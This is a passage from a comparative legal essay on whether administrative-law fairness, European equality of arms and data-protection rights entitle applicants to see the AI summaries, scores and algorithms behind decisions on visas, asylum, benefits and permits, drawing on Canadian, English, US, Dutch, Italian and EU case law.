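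German and Austrian lawyers reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Zußner and Wang's *Case 2* (2026), a comparative chapter with contributors from several countries, considers a hypothetical Ms Tramp, who is refused a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk after an AI program gives a negative opinion. In Austria she would win, without needing the program's source code, because the authority gave inadequate reasons. The administrative court would then decide her application itself. In Zußner's *Case 3* (2026), on an algorithm that assigns jobs, the Austrian court must likewise find the facts and give its own reasons rather than simply adopt the algorithm's result. It has no power to make the authority hand over the code.

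The German contributors, Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer, consider what would happen if the law let a self-learning program exercise discretion, which it does not now. They argue that source code is probably "neither necessary nor sufficient" as an explanation, because few claimants or judges could read it and a machine-learning system's code does not contain clear rules. Italian courts disagree and have ordered authorities to release code as an administrative document.

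German law protects a secretive authority less than it first appears to. An authority may supply missing reasons later, but they must be the considerations that actually led to the decision. If a program produced the result, the authority must find out which factors determined it and tell the court. If the program is too opaque for that, the court will bar the authority from using it when it decides again. By the same logic, if an official refused Ruth's payment because of a sentence in a summary, the authority would have to admit that, though it could keep the summariser's code secret.

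### When the aid rewrites the evidence

The main objection is that a tool that generates text can change the evidence the official sees. Justice Battista's reasoning in *Mehrara* gives this objection some support. He found Chinook's output irrelevant partly because the tool, at least in its current form, did not rework or characterise the evidence. A summariser such as ACS does both. The most detailed Canadian ruling in favour of non-disclosure therefore depends partly on a condition that the newer tools do not meet.

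A refusal from early 2026 illustrates what can go wrong. Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, because her duties did not match the occupation she had claimed, according to an immigration advice column by Powell (2026). The refusal described her as assembling control circuits, building robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, relaying the Toronto Star, reports that the letter included a notice that generative AI had been used, that an officer had verified the generated content, and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. Her lawyer said, "I would love to see what the officer saw."

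Supporters of this view can fairly reply that Adé spotted the mistake because it was in the reasons, and would have done so without any notice about AI. A human assistant who mixed up two files could have caused the same error. Supporters argue that a false sentence that matters will appear in the reasons, and that if a summary leaves out something important, the reasons will not mention it, which is how Mehrara won. The official also has a duty to read the original evidence.

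The reply works best where reasons are detailed and the mistake concerns a definite fact, and less well where a summary affects the official's general impression. An asylum summary that drops dates and names could lead an official to find the account "vague", and the applicant would then see an ordinary judgement about credibility with no sign that the summary caused it. Visa officers need not mention every document, so their reasons can lawfully leave even larger gaps. Adé's letter also weakens the argument from cost, because a department that can put a notice about generative AI in a refusal letter can hardly claim that telling people is impractical, although a notice reveals much less than the text itself would.

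In *Mehrara* and *Ilyas* the court sent the applications back to a different officer and gave no instructions about software. In February 2024 an officer using Chinook refused, within days, a couple from India who wanted to visit their children at Canadian universities. They needed four rounds of judicial review to win, according to CILA's *When Justice Requires Persistence*, written by their own lawyer. The account does not prove that Chinook caused the refusals. But if a false summary stays on a file, the next officer may well start from it, and a court that has looked only at the reasons will not know to remove it.

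## The view that common-law fairness requires disclosure

Kémy Adé's lawyer wanted to see the material the visa officer had seen. The common-law duty to disclose sometimes entitles a person to see such material. Lawyers who rely on this duty think it applies whether a colleague, a consultant or a language model wrote the material.

No court appears to have applied the duty to an AI summary. The argument that courts should draws on older cases about life sentences, drug appraisals, legal aid fees and prison security ratings. Barristers relied on several of these cases in an opinion for Open Rights Group on the Home Office's asylum tools, signed in February 2026.

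### The gist of the case

The modern starting point is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993). Doody and three other men were serving mandatory life sentences for murder. After hearing from the judges, the Home Secretary fixed the part of each sentence that the man would serve as punishment. The men could work out these periods, which ranged from 11 to as many as 20 years, but the Home Secretary refused to tell them his reasons. Lord Mustill recorded that they hoped to find errors of fact or reasoning and use them to persuade the Home Secretary to change his mind or, if that failed, to go to court.

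The Lords ruled that the Home Secretary must tell a prisoner the period the judges had recommended, let him respond in writing, and give reasons for departing from their recommendation. Lord Mustill reasoned that people usually cannot make "worthwhile representations" without knowing what may weigh against them, so fairness will very often require the decision-maker to tell them the gist of the case they have to answer.

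He also set limits. What fairness demands depends on the context, especially the statute that gives the official the power. A claimant must show that the procedure was actually unfair, not just that a fairer one was possible. According to 11KBW's *Natural Justice*, a note by a London barristers' chambers, the Privy Council restated the principles in 2025 in *Hart v Wing-San Chin*, including that the chance to respond may come either before or after the decision.

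*Doody* alone would probably not entitle Ruth Calder to a copy of her AI summary. The gist of the case against her is that the agency thinks she can walk to the shops. An official could put that to her by telephone without mentioning software, and she could answer it. But she would not learn that the claim came from a faulty summary, which might contain other mistakes that nobody put to her.

### A model the company could not run

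*Eisai v NICE* (2008) required disclosure of more than the gist. NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments are worth their cost, had approved Eisai's Alzheimer's drug only for limited use, relying on an economic model that estimated the cost of each extra year of good-quality life. NICE sent Eisai a read-only copy, so the company could inspect the model but could not change its inputs and assumptions to see how much the result changed.

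According to Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, the Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to give Eisai a version of the model that the company could run. The model was central to NICE's decision, and Eisai could test its reliability only by running it. Lord Justice Richards wrote that courts should be "very slow" to let administrative inconvenience stand in the way. According to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*, the Law Lords refused NICE permission to appeal, and NICE accepted that it must release working versions on request.

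On this reasoning, how much an authority must disclose depends on what it takes to find a mistake. To challenge a risk score, Ruth might need to know how the score would change if one of her answers were different. A summary is easier to check, because she only has to compare it with the transcript.

*Eisai* did not create a general rule that NICE must always release its full model. A year later, the maker of an osteoporosis drug argued that it had, but Mr Justice Holman rejected this in the High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009). He read *Eisai* as a decision about its particular facts, including the absence of any real duty of confidence over the model in that case.

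### The analysis missing from a consultation

*The Law Society v The Lord Chancellor* (High Court, 2018) concerned the fees of solicitors who defend people on legal aid, which depend partly on the number of pages of prosecution evidence. A 2014 ruling had led officials to count more electronic evidence as pages, and the Ministry of Justice proposed to recover the extra cost by lowering the maximum number of paid pages from 10,000 to 6,000. In the most serious trials this could reduce the top fee by 37%. The Legal Aid Agency had estimated that the ruling cost £33 million a year, and the ministry appears to have chosen 6,000 because it would save about that much. The consultation papers mentioned neither the estimate nor the analysis behind it.

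The Lord Chancellor's lawyers argued that experienced solicitors could have inferred that an analysis existed and asked for it, since the papers gave an official's email address. The judges found it "difficult to express in language of appropriate moderation" why this had no merit. One solicitor had complained in his response that no empirical evidence supported the proposal, and nobody at the ministry corrected him. An asylum applicant who assumes that only a person has worked on the file is in much the same position.

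To decide whether non-disclosure had made the consultation unlawful, the court considered:

- the nature and potential impact of the proposal;
- how important the information was to the justification for it;
- whether there was a good reason to withhold the information;
- whether withholding it harmed the people consulted.

The judges accepted that a public body need not publish all its advice when it consults, which is consistent with *Bushell*. But the analysis left out of this consultation was the basis of the proposal, the ministry gave no reason for omitting it, and an economist instructed by the Law Society had found two serious flaws in it. The court quashed the regulations, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Unfair and irrational recent criminal legal aid cuts are declared unlawful*.

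The judgment also helps people who want to prove a technical mistake. An error that no layperson would notice can make a decision irrational if it is "incontrovertible" once an expert has explained it. If competent experts could reasonably disagree, the challenge fails. A false sentence in a summary should easily pass this test, but an omission may not, because the Home Office's own specialists often disagree about whether a summary is good enough.

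*Eisai* and the Law Society case concerned consultations on guidance and rules for whole groups. *Ames v Lord Chancellor*, decided the same year as the Law Society case, concerned an individual decision and a secret tool. A man facing a complex fraud trial challenged the fee that the Legal Aid Agency had offered his barristers. The agency had used a "calculator" that it refused to show them. Legal Action Group's *Legal Aid Agency loses judicial review on fees in complex cases* reports that the final offer was just over £1.2 million, based on 1.3 million pages of evidence, while the defence team thought that nearly 100 million pages needed review. According to Legal Futures' *Client wins JR over fees on offer to his barristers*, the judges compared successive offers and suspected that the calculator might be the "sole determinant" of the fee. They held that the secrecy had made the process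 seriously unfair. The Law Gazette quoted Lord Justice Holroyde as saying that the agency owed barristers "a duty of transparency and clarity" about the tool.

### The prison's scoring matrix

Canada's Supreme Court dealt with a computerised score in *May v Ferndale Institution* (2005). Terry May and several other men serving life sentences were in Ferndale, a minimum-security prison in British Columbia. The prison service moved them to medium security, without accusing them of new misconduct, after a review of prisoners serving life who had not completed a programme for violent offenders. A computer program, the Security Reclassification Scale, had helped to produce their higher security ratings.

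The men received a list of the factors behind their ratings. They asked for the scoring matrix, which set out how many points each factor carried and how the total determined the rating, but the prison service told them it was not available. The majority held that "as a matter of logic and common sense" the service should have disclosed it, because a prisoner cannot check or challenge a score without knowing how the program calculated it. The court declared the transfers void and ordered the men's return to minimum security.

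*May* is probably the clearest ruling by a senior common-law court on this point, but it rests partly on Canadian legislation that requires the prison service to give a prisoner the information it will consider in such a decision, or a summary of it. The prisoners were also losing some of their liberty, while Fatemah Mehrara was asking for a study permit, for which Canadian courts require much less procedure. These differences help explain why the Canadian visa cases were decided the other way.

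### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

American claimants rely on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking a person's property, including benefits they are entitled to, without due process of law. In *K.W. v Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the way Idaho set their annual care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The budgets paid for help that let them live in the community. In 2011 many of the budgets fell sharply, some by about 40%, and the state did not explain why in its letters. Idaho had calculated the new budgets with a formula it called a trade secret.

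The lawsuit forced the state to reveal the formula and showed that Idaho had discarded much of the supporting data because of errors. An injunction held budgets at their earlier level while the case continued, and a federal appeals court upheld the injunction in 2015. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the state had violated due process because the formula was too unreliable and the notices gave people too little information to contest a cut. He ordered Idaho to repair the formula and test it regularly, explain its reductions properly, and ensure that people who could not manage an appeal alone had help.

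Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state began to use an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood and six others sued after losing an average of 43% of their hours. One of them, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. When the state announced the new rules, it did not make clear to the public that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm, and a trial judge struck down the rule in 2018. The litigation also exposed mistakes in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy.

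*Ledgerwood* depended on a state statute about how agencies announce new rules, so it resembles the Law Society case more than *Doody*. Judge Winmill's ruling is closer to what Ruth would need, because it dealt with letters to individuals. Neither case binds British courts. In both states, the software set the size of the benefit, and a person who could show that the calculation was wrong had more or less won.

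### Disclosure once a claim has begun

If a public body withholds material and the person goes to court, the duty of candour may still lead to its disclosure. The duty covers facts that harm the body's case, and a court can order a body that breaches it to pay costs. In the Law Society case, the importance of the £33 million analysis became clear only when the Lord Chancellor filed his defence and evidence in April 2018. The Law Society's economist could then examine it and find the flaws, but by then the solicitors' claim was already under way.

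A person who suspects that an official used an AI summary may have to bring a judicial review claim before the duty of candour helps them. Claims normally have a three-month limit, and a judge must agree that a claim is arguable before it can proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty begins with the claim or with the letters the parties exchange beforehand. In his lecture, Sales argued for the earlier point in disputes about automated systems, because claimants need to know how a system works to show that they have an arguable case. He also suggested that courts could extend the time limit. If there are signs of a systemic fault, they could require the authority to explain the system, since it has the information.

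These changes would help a claimant like Haghshenas, who knew about Chinook but could not show what it had done. They would help less when people never learn about the tool or when the authority has deleted its output, as Canada's immigration department does with Chinook's working notes.

### The barristers' case against the Home Office

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* is a joint opinion by Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They accept much of what ministers say. They do not consider AI summaries unlawful in themselves, and they think officials who use ACS and APS still appear to make their own decisions. They also doubt that a court would enforce the whole AI Playbook as binding policy, although they expect judges to consult it. Much of their argument depends on the stakes, because English courts examine asylum decisions especially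 closely.

The barristers begin with the Home Office's decision to adopt the tools. Under the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1970s case about schools, a public body must take reasonable steps to gather the information relevant to a decision. They also cite *Law Society v Lord Chancellor* (2024), a High Court case about legal aid fees, in support of a duty to make the necessary inquiries. They argue that the Home Office must measure how often each tool is inaccurate, find out whether it makes decisions worse, test it for bias, consider alternatives and keep monitoring it. Sales also thought the duty could cover the risk of bias. Since the opinion, the Home Office has checked some live ACS summaries and stopped specialist testing of APS, so this argument may now be stronger against APS.

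The barristers next argue, on grounds of rationality, that an official must consider all the relevant evidence, and that processing it with a tool is not enough. If a summary leaves out something important and the official relies on it, the decision may be unlawful. They concede that "no issue would arise" if the official properly considers all the original material, but they could find no clear guidance requiring this. Two months later Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence. This partly answers the criticism, but it does not show whether officials do so.

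A summary could also cause an error of fact. The High Court described the test in 2018 as whether a mistake about an uncontentious and verifiable fact played a material part in the reasoning. The line "Claimant walks to local shops", if wrong, could meet this test because the transcript would show the mistake. A summary that mentions an applicant's day in custody in 2019 but omits their three weeks in 2022 contains no false statement, so the applicant would have to argue instead that the official overlooked evidence.

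The barristers argue last that fairness itself entitles applicants to know that AI is being used in their claim and how, and to receive the summary. They think this applies most strongly to ACS, because the applicant supplied the information and is well placed to correct it. They compare the Home Office's silence with the secrecy in *Eisai* and *Ames*, and with *Roberts* (2025), a case about the DWP's deductions from a claimant's benefit. They conclude that the silence is "likely to be unlawful". The Home Office had said in a freedom-of-information reply, which Open Rights Group quotes, that the tool is an additional aid and that the official still has to review the full transcript.

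### From secret material to a summary of one's own words

The weakest step in this argument is treating the summary as material that counts against the applicant. In *Doody*, *Eisai*, *Ames* and *May*, the authority held something the other side did not have, such as the judges' recommendations or the scoring matrix. An asylum applicant already knows what they said in the interview and can check the transcript. If the official reads the whole transcript, the summary may have no effect. The barristers' concession about rationality adds to the difficulty, because the Home Office can say that no fairness issue arises in that case either.

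The barristers would answer that ACS writes new text, which may "filter out" the facts that matter most. The applicant has never seen that text and cannot guess what is missing from it. The barristers could also rely on *Kanda*, the case of the dismissed police inspector. Lord Denning refused to ask whether the report that Kanda never saw had influenced the officer who judged him, because the risk that it might have was enough. On that approach, an applicant would not have to prove that the official relied on the summary, which is almost impossible to do from outside. This answer is fairly persuasive for a summariser and much weaker for a search tool.

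The four considerations from the Law Society case mostly favour disclosure too, although the judges devised them for consultations. A refused asylum claim can have grave consequences. Sending the applicant a summary that already exists would take little effort, and the applicant could correct mistakes in it before the decision. The disputed consideration is how important the summary is to the decision, which will vary between officials.

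A further obstacle is that most people refused asylum can appeal to a tribunal, and a judge may decide that this gives them enough opportunity to respond. The men in *Doody* had no such appeal. The barristers count a robust appeals process as a safeguard when they discuss the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. But an appeal comes only after a refusal, and by then the applicant may have waited months to correct a mistake that they could have pointed out in an afternoon.

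The other obstacle is that, since 2015, English courts have generally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. The Home Office could argue that it would have refused the claim anyway, and the applicant might need the summary to show otherwise.

The first successful claim may therefore come from someone whose refusal letter contains a false statement that appears in the summary but not in the transcript. A judge could set that decision aside for an error of fact without deciding whether applicants have a right to be told about AI. Canadian judges have similarly set aside visa refusals for inadequate reasons without ruling against the use of Chinook software.

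## The view that European equality of arms requires disclosure

The barristers who advised Open Rights Group relied mainly on English cases about fair decision-making. Lawyers in continental Europe more often start with the fairness of the court hearing that follows a decision. They argue that the two sides are not on equal terms if an authority defends a decision that software helped to produce and its opponent cannot examine what the software did. Dutch judges have taken this argument furthest, in disputes about nitrogen pollution and house prices. Whether it helps a benefit claimant or an asylum seeker depends first on which European rights each can invoke, and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not cover both.

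### Benefits fall inside Article 6 and immigration outside it

Ruth Calder could rely on Article 6. The European Court of Human Rights applied it to sickness insurance in *Feldbrugge v the Netherlands* (1986) and to a tax-funded disability allowance for people without means in *Salesi v Italy* (1993). Geziena Feldbrugge's position was close to Ruth's. An insurance body had stopped her sickness payments because it thought she was fit to work. The judge who rejected her appeal relied on reports by two medical experts and gave her no chance to read them or object. The Court found that she had not had a fair hearing.

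The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Maaouia v. France* (2000) prevents an asylum seeker from using that precedent. Nouri Maaouia, a Tunisian with a French wife, had refused to obey a deportation order, and a criminal court banned him from France for ten years. An administrative court later quashed the deportation order, but getting the ban lifted took from August 1994 to January 1998. He complained that this was too slow for a fair hearing. The Court held that Article 6 did not apply because the ban did not determine his civil rights, even though it seriously affected his family life and his chances of work. The judges drew support from a 1984 protocol to the Convention that gives foreigners some separate, more limited guarantees against expulsion. They reasoned that states were unlikely to have written it if they had thought Article 6 already covered the subject. The UK has not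 ratified that protocol.

Other Convention rights still protect people facing removal, chiefly Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment, and Article 13, which guarantees an effective remedy. Bhavya Johari, a law lecturer who wrote about AI summaries for the Refugee Law Initiative in 2026, relies on both. In *M.S.S. v Belgium and Greece* (2011), the Court found that the failings of Greece's asylum procedure breached Article 13 taken together with Article 3, although Greece had not expelled the applicant. Johari reasons that an appeal is meaningless if neither the applicant nor the lawyer knows that a summary exists. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the Greek system had failed almost completely, and a single bad summary would be a much smaller fault. A state could also reply that an appeal judge who reads the whole transcript provides the remedy. These articles give little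 guidance on which documents a person may see, except in the cases on secret evidence in expulsions.

Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights offers more. It gives anyone who claims a breach of their rights under EU law the right to a remedy and a fair hearing, without the "civil rights" limit, so it covers asylum claims in the member states. It does not help the people whose interviews ACS summarises, because the Charter stopped being part of British law at the end of 2020.

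Article 41 of the Charter looks even more useful because it includes a right of access to one's file, but it binds only the EU's own institutions. National authorities applying EU law must instead respect the *rights of the defence*, a general principle. In *Ispas* (2017), two Romanian taxpayers disputed a VAT assessment without having seen the file behind it. The EU's Court of Justice held that they must be able to obtain, on request, the information and documents the authority had considered in making its decision, unless a public interest justified a restriction. A summary that an official opened and read seems to fit that description, although the case did not involve software. The new EU regulation on asylum procedures, which has applied since 12 June 2026, contains no duty to disclose the use of AI, according to Johari, so an applicant would have to rely on general principles like this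 one.

### A report that the parents saw too late

Jocelyne Mantovanelli was 20 when she went into hospital in Nancy, France, in January 1981 with an infected thumb. Surgeons operated repeatedly over the following year, and her anaesthetic included halothane on eleven occasions. She died of hepatitis in March 1982. Her parents blamed the halothane and sued the public hospital. The administrative court appointed a professor to report on whether the doctors had used the drug properly. He interviewed five members of the hospital's staff, including the anaesthetist and the surgeon who had performed the last operation. He did not tell the parents the dates of the interviews, although French law required him to. He also used documents that they had not seen. He found that the doctors had followed accepted practice, and the court dismissed the claim.

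In *Case of Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6 by five votes to four, even though the parents had received the expert's report more than three years before the hearing. The majority was not convinced that they had had a real chance to answer it. The expert had to answer the same question as the French court, in a technical field that the judges did not know, so his report was likely to have a "preponderant influence" on them. The French courts had also refused to order a new report. In those circumstances, the parents could have put their case effectively only while the expert was still working.

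Three of the dissenting judges thought three years gave the parents ample time to comment, if necessary with help from their own medical expert. The fourth pointed out that judges constantly assess expert reports on subjects outside their expertise.

Even the majority did not lay down a general right to take part in the making of evidence. It stated that the principle applies to proceedings in a "tribunal", and that the parties need not always be allowed to attend an expert's interviews or see the documents the expert used. "Too late" in *Mantovanelli* meant after the court's own expert had finished, whereas Ruth would want to correct "Claimant walks to local shops" after the authority had taken its decision. If she can put the transcript before a tribunal that decides her claim afresh and gives no special weight to the sentence in the summary, *Mantovanelli* helps her little.

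She would have a better argument if the tribunal deferred to the agency's account of the facts. In *Korošec v Slovenia* (2015), a man with muscular dystrophy sought a higher allowance for the help he needed. The Slovenian courts relied on medical opinions from commissions inside the insurance institute that had refused him, and would not appoint an independent expert. The European Court of Human Rights held that this put him at a substantial disadvantage. An agency's AI summary also comes from one side of the dispute, so a tribunal would repeat the Slovenian courts' mistake if it treated the summary as a neutral record of the interview, but not if it ignored the summary.

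### The nitrogen calculator

Nobody doubted that software had determined the outcome in the AERIUS cases. AERIUS estimates how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory will deposit on protected nature areas. From July 2015, Dutch regulations required authorities to use it when they granted permits under a national programme. The programme allocated room for new pollution because total pollution was predicted to fall. Applicants had requested 4,299 permits by the end of 2016.

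The Raad van State (Council of State) is the highest Dutch court for most disputes with public bodies. In its *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a conservation group challenged permits for six farms near the peat bogs of the southern Netherlands. The judges accepted that partly automated decisions were efficient, but saw a risk that people could not check them, because outsiders lacked insight into the choices, data and assumptions behind the system. Such a decision is a "black box" to a person who wants to fight it, and the judges concluded that this could put the parties in an unequal position in court.

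To prevent this, they required the responsible ministers to publish those choices, data and assumptions fully, in time and on their own initiative. The publication had to let outsiders assess the material, or have someone assess it for them, and dispute it with reasons.

The judges then applied this standard to the group's objections. The programme depended heavily on nitrogen pollution continuing to fall under existing policies. The group pointed out that measurements showed no fall in the concentration of ammonia in the air since 2000, although calculated emissions had gone down. The provincial authority replied that the forecast allowed for this. The judges found nothing in the programme or its supporting papers that showed how, and upheld the objection. The group only had to raise a serious doubt about the forecast, and the authority then had to explain how it had made it. Haghshenas,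 the work-permit applicant in the Canadian Chinook case, would have been much better off under this rule.

A second AERIUS ruling, of July 2018, made the duty more manageable. According to the Dutch administrative lawyers Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, the court distinguished data that a user enters for a particular decision from the standard dataset that the software uses for everyone. The authority must disclose the choices it made about the entered data without waiting for a request, though not necessarily every figure. It has to supply the standard dataset only when a person says that they need it for their appeal and, where possible, specifies which part.

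The AERIUS passages on disclosure do not cite Article 6. Verboeket and van den Brink trace the duty to disclose to two principles of Dutch administrative law, that authorities must prepare decisions with care and give reasons for them, and connect it with equality of arms. A court in The Hague later also connected the duty with the right to private life in its ruling on SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud. The Dutch cases therefore show what equality of arms can require when national judges take it seriously, but they do not prove that the Convention requires the same of every European state.

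### House prices and the documents in the case

Dutch municipalities base property tax on home values that they estimate largely with computer models. In August 2018 the Hoge Raad, the Dutch Supreme Court, ruled on a dispute over such a valuation. An article in *Het procesdossier* by de Bont (2020), a tax lawyer and professor, sets out the court's reasoning at length. The judges borrowed the Council of State's language about black boxes and unequal positions, and applied it to any decision that results wholly or partly from an automated process. If the person concerned wants to check the choices, data and assumptions behind the decision, the authority must make them available for inspection and verification. This applies even when the information is not yet recorded in a document, so an authority may have to produce a new explanation.

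One court required the ministers in the AERIUS case to publish unasked, while under the other's ruling the municipality's duty begins when the homeowner wants to check the valuation. A homeowner knows that the municipality has valued the house and can easily suspect that it used a model, but a person whose interview a language model has summarised has no similar reason to suspect one.

Dutch law also gives people a right to the "documents relating to the case", which the authority must send to the court and the other side. The Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) counts relevant data in databases among these documents and, as de Bont explains, defines them generously. A person is entitled to a document if they give adequate reasons to think it may have played some part in the decision. A judge may not refuse the request merely because the other evidence would be enough to decide against the person,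 since the missing document might have changed that view. Documents that the tax inspector had available but never used can count too. In *ECLI:NL:HR:2018:1319* (2018), an income-tax case decided on the same day as the valuation dispute, the court added that an inspector must produce a relevant document even if the taxpayer already has a copy.

These rules would defeat several answers a British department might give to a request for an ACS summary, such as that the official relied on the transcript instead, or that the department would have refused the claim anyway. But Dutch law has an exception that could matter a great deal. Since May 2018 the test has centred on the judge's task, and a document the inspector used need not be disclosed if it no longer bears on anything the judge has to decide. A Dutch authority could argue that its summary falls within this exception because the judge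 has the transcript.

Most of these rulings come from tax cases. Verboeket and van den Brink also cite a 2019 decision of the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security, in support of the duty to disclose, so the duty probably extends beyond tax and the environment. De Bont, who acts in tax disputes, is unhappy with the results. Taxpayers fight for papers whose contents they cannot know, a separate chamber may have to rule on secrecy, and the papers often turn out to be useless to both sides. This also makes the file longer and the case slower. De Bont proposes keeping a broad right to inspect everything but sending the judge only what the parties select. This seems sensible for AI output, because Ruth needs to read the summary but the tribunal needs it only if she finds something wrong in it.

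### Italian teachers and airline passengers

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, reached a stricter conclusion in April 2019. After a school reform, the education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some were sent far from home, to kinds of school they had not preferred, while lower-ranked colleagues received the posts they wanted. The court accepted that an authority may use an algorithm for such a task, but treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form. It therefore held that people must be able to know who made the algorithm, how they made it, how it decides and which data it treats as relevant, and that judges must be able to review it fully. Because it was impossible to understand how the ministry had assigned the posts, the court found the procedure unlawful on that ground alone.

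In December 2019 the same court decided more teachers' cases and added that software companies cannot rely on commercial secrecy, because by supplying a public authority they accept the transparency that public power requires. The court also held that a person must be able to check the algorithm's result and confirm or reject it, and it drew on the right to good administration in the EU Charter.

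The teachers did not need to show that the algorithm had treated any of them wrongly. Canadian visa applicants, by contrast, have had to prove harm from software whose output the department deletes. The Italian approach avoids this problem, but it works best where the algorithm really is a rule that ranks everyone by the same criteria. ACS gives a model instructions on what to include in a summary, rather than applying a rule to a claim. Publishing those instructions would help explain why summaries omit certain facts, but would not reveal what the model left out of one applicant's summary.

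The EU's Court of Justice considered automated selection in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human-rights organisation had challenged Belgium's law requiring airlines to pass passenger records to the authorities. Software compares the records with police databases and with preset criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff then review each match. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, this review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks were false matches.

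It read the EU directive behind the Belgian law as forbidding self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention. One of its reasons was that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a person, that person may lose the effective remedy that Article 47 guarantees.

The Court then divided disclosure into two stages. While the authorities are dealing with the case, they need not reveal the criteria or the programs, but they must enable the person to understand how these work well enough to decide whether to go to court. Once the person goes to court, both the judge and, except where state security is at risk, the person must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs operate.

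This is the clearest statement by a European court that equal access in litigation extends to software, and it applies even though officials review every match. A government therefore cannot answer an Article 47 claim simply by pointing to human review. But the ruling concerned a security measure that collected data on huge numbers of people, and the Court read the directive narrowly to uphold it. A tool that summarises one person's interview interferes much less with privacy. An applicant would have to argue from the Court's reasoning about remedies, because the ban on self-learning criteria does not obviously apply to a summary.

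### The immigration minute

The strongest European authority for keeping an official's working papers private also comes from the Netherlands. Case officers in the Dutch immigration service wrote a "minute" for the colleague who would sign the decision. It contained the applicant's personal details and statements, the history of the case, and a legal analysis. Until July 2009 the service gave applicants the minute on request. It stopped because the requests took too much time, applicants often misread the legal analysis, and officials had begun to record less of their discussion. Three applicants for residence permits then asked for their minutes under data-protection law, which entitles people to the personal data that organisations hold on them.

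In *YS and Others* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the facts about the applicant in the minute were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists to let people check that data about them are accurate and have mistakes corrected. An applicant cannot check a legal analysis for accuracy, but can challenge it on appeal. The authority could provide a full and intelligible summary of the personal data instead of the minute itself. The Court also held that the applicants could not rely on Article 41 of the Charter against a national authority. It did not decide whether the general principle behind Article 41 might give them access to the file, because the Dutch courts had not asked.

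The Court has since taken a wider view of personal data. In *Nowak* (2017) it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data, even though they express the examiner's opinion. In a 2023 case about a credit agency it held that people are entitled to a faithful reproduction of their data, and to extracts or whole documents when they need them to exercise their rights.

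### Expert report or internal note?

An AI summary of an interview has some of the features of each. No European court appears to have decided which comparison is better.

An AI summary of an applicant's interview resembles the report in *Mantovanelli* because someone other than the decision-maker has selected the important facts from a larger body of evidence, and the person concerned had no part in the selection. The summary may also have considerable influence, since officials given summaries in the Home Office's pilot spent 32% less time on the transcript. One of the majority judges in *Mantovanelli* suggested asking whether the expert's answer had been decisive and whether the procedure for producing the report allowed the other side to take part. An applicant could easily read a two-page summary and correct it before the official decides, just as the expert could have invited Jocelyne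 Mantovanelli's parents to his interviews without practical difficulty.

But the professor was the court's expert, and he answered the question the court had to decide, in a field its judges did not know. A summariser is a tool of one party, and it condenses an ordinary conversation that any judge can read. If the authority never files the summary, it is not evidence before the tribunal in the sense of Article 6. EU law also requires appeal courts in asylum cases to examine the facts afresh, which strengthens the argument that the summary no longer matters by the time of the hearing.

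Like the minute, an ACS summary helps the official prepare the decision and has no legal effect of its own. This similarity favours the authority, but most of the reasons the Dutch service gave for withholding minutes fit ACS badly. Officials write minutes for colleagues and will write less if applicants can read them, but a language model's output will not become less frank because an applicant might read it. Applicants are also unlikely to misread an account of their own words. The work of answering requests is still a reason to withhold summaries, but that work should be small.

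The minute in *YS* contained both facts about the applicant and a legal analysis, and an ACS summary resembles the first part. It sets out what a person said happened to them. The applicant can compare it with the transcript and have mistakes corrected, which the Court thought could not be done with a legal analysis. On the Court's reasoning, the summary is therefore probably personal data. In 2014 the Court accepted that a summary of the personal data could be enough, but a summary of the ACS summary would be useless here, because the applicant needs the exact words to find the error. The 2023 ruling supports a claim to the text itself.

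The case for disclosure would vary by tool. A risk score is closest to the expert report, since neither the person nor the judge can assess its technical verdict without help, and the AERIUS rules suit it well. Draft reasons look more like the legal analysis in the minute, which a person can answer by appealing against the final version. Search results from country policy notes do not closely resemble either.

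The case for disclosing summaries under European law is therefore fairly good, but equality of arms in the strict Article 6 sense is not the best ground for it. The rights of the defence already apply when the authority makes its decision, as *Ispas* shows, and applicants can argue from *YS* that the summary is their own data. Article 6 adds most where a court reviews only whether the authority could reasonably have found the facts as it did. The authority's account of the interview then carries weight in court, and a person who cannot see how the authority arrived at it is at a real disadvantage.

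Most of these routes begin with a request. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2020 that a person who asks for a document must make it plausible that the document exists. The conservation group could easily meet that condition because a published regulation named AERIUS as the tool that authorities had to use. An asylum seeker who was not told that their file contained a summary would have to guess that it was there.

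## The view that notice and explanation need legislation

Supporters of legislation argue that people who do not know software was used in their case will never ask about it. Judges can rule only on disputes that people bring to them, but a parliament can require every authority to tell everyone affected before anything has gone wrong.

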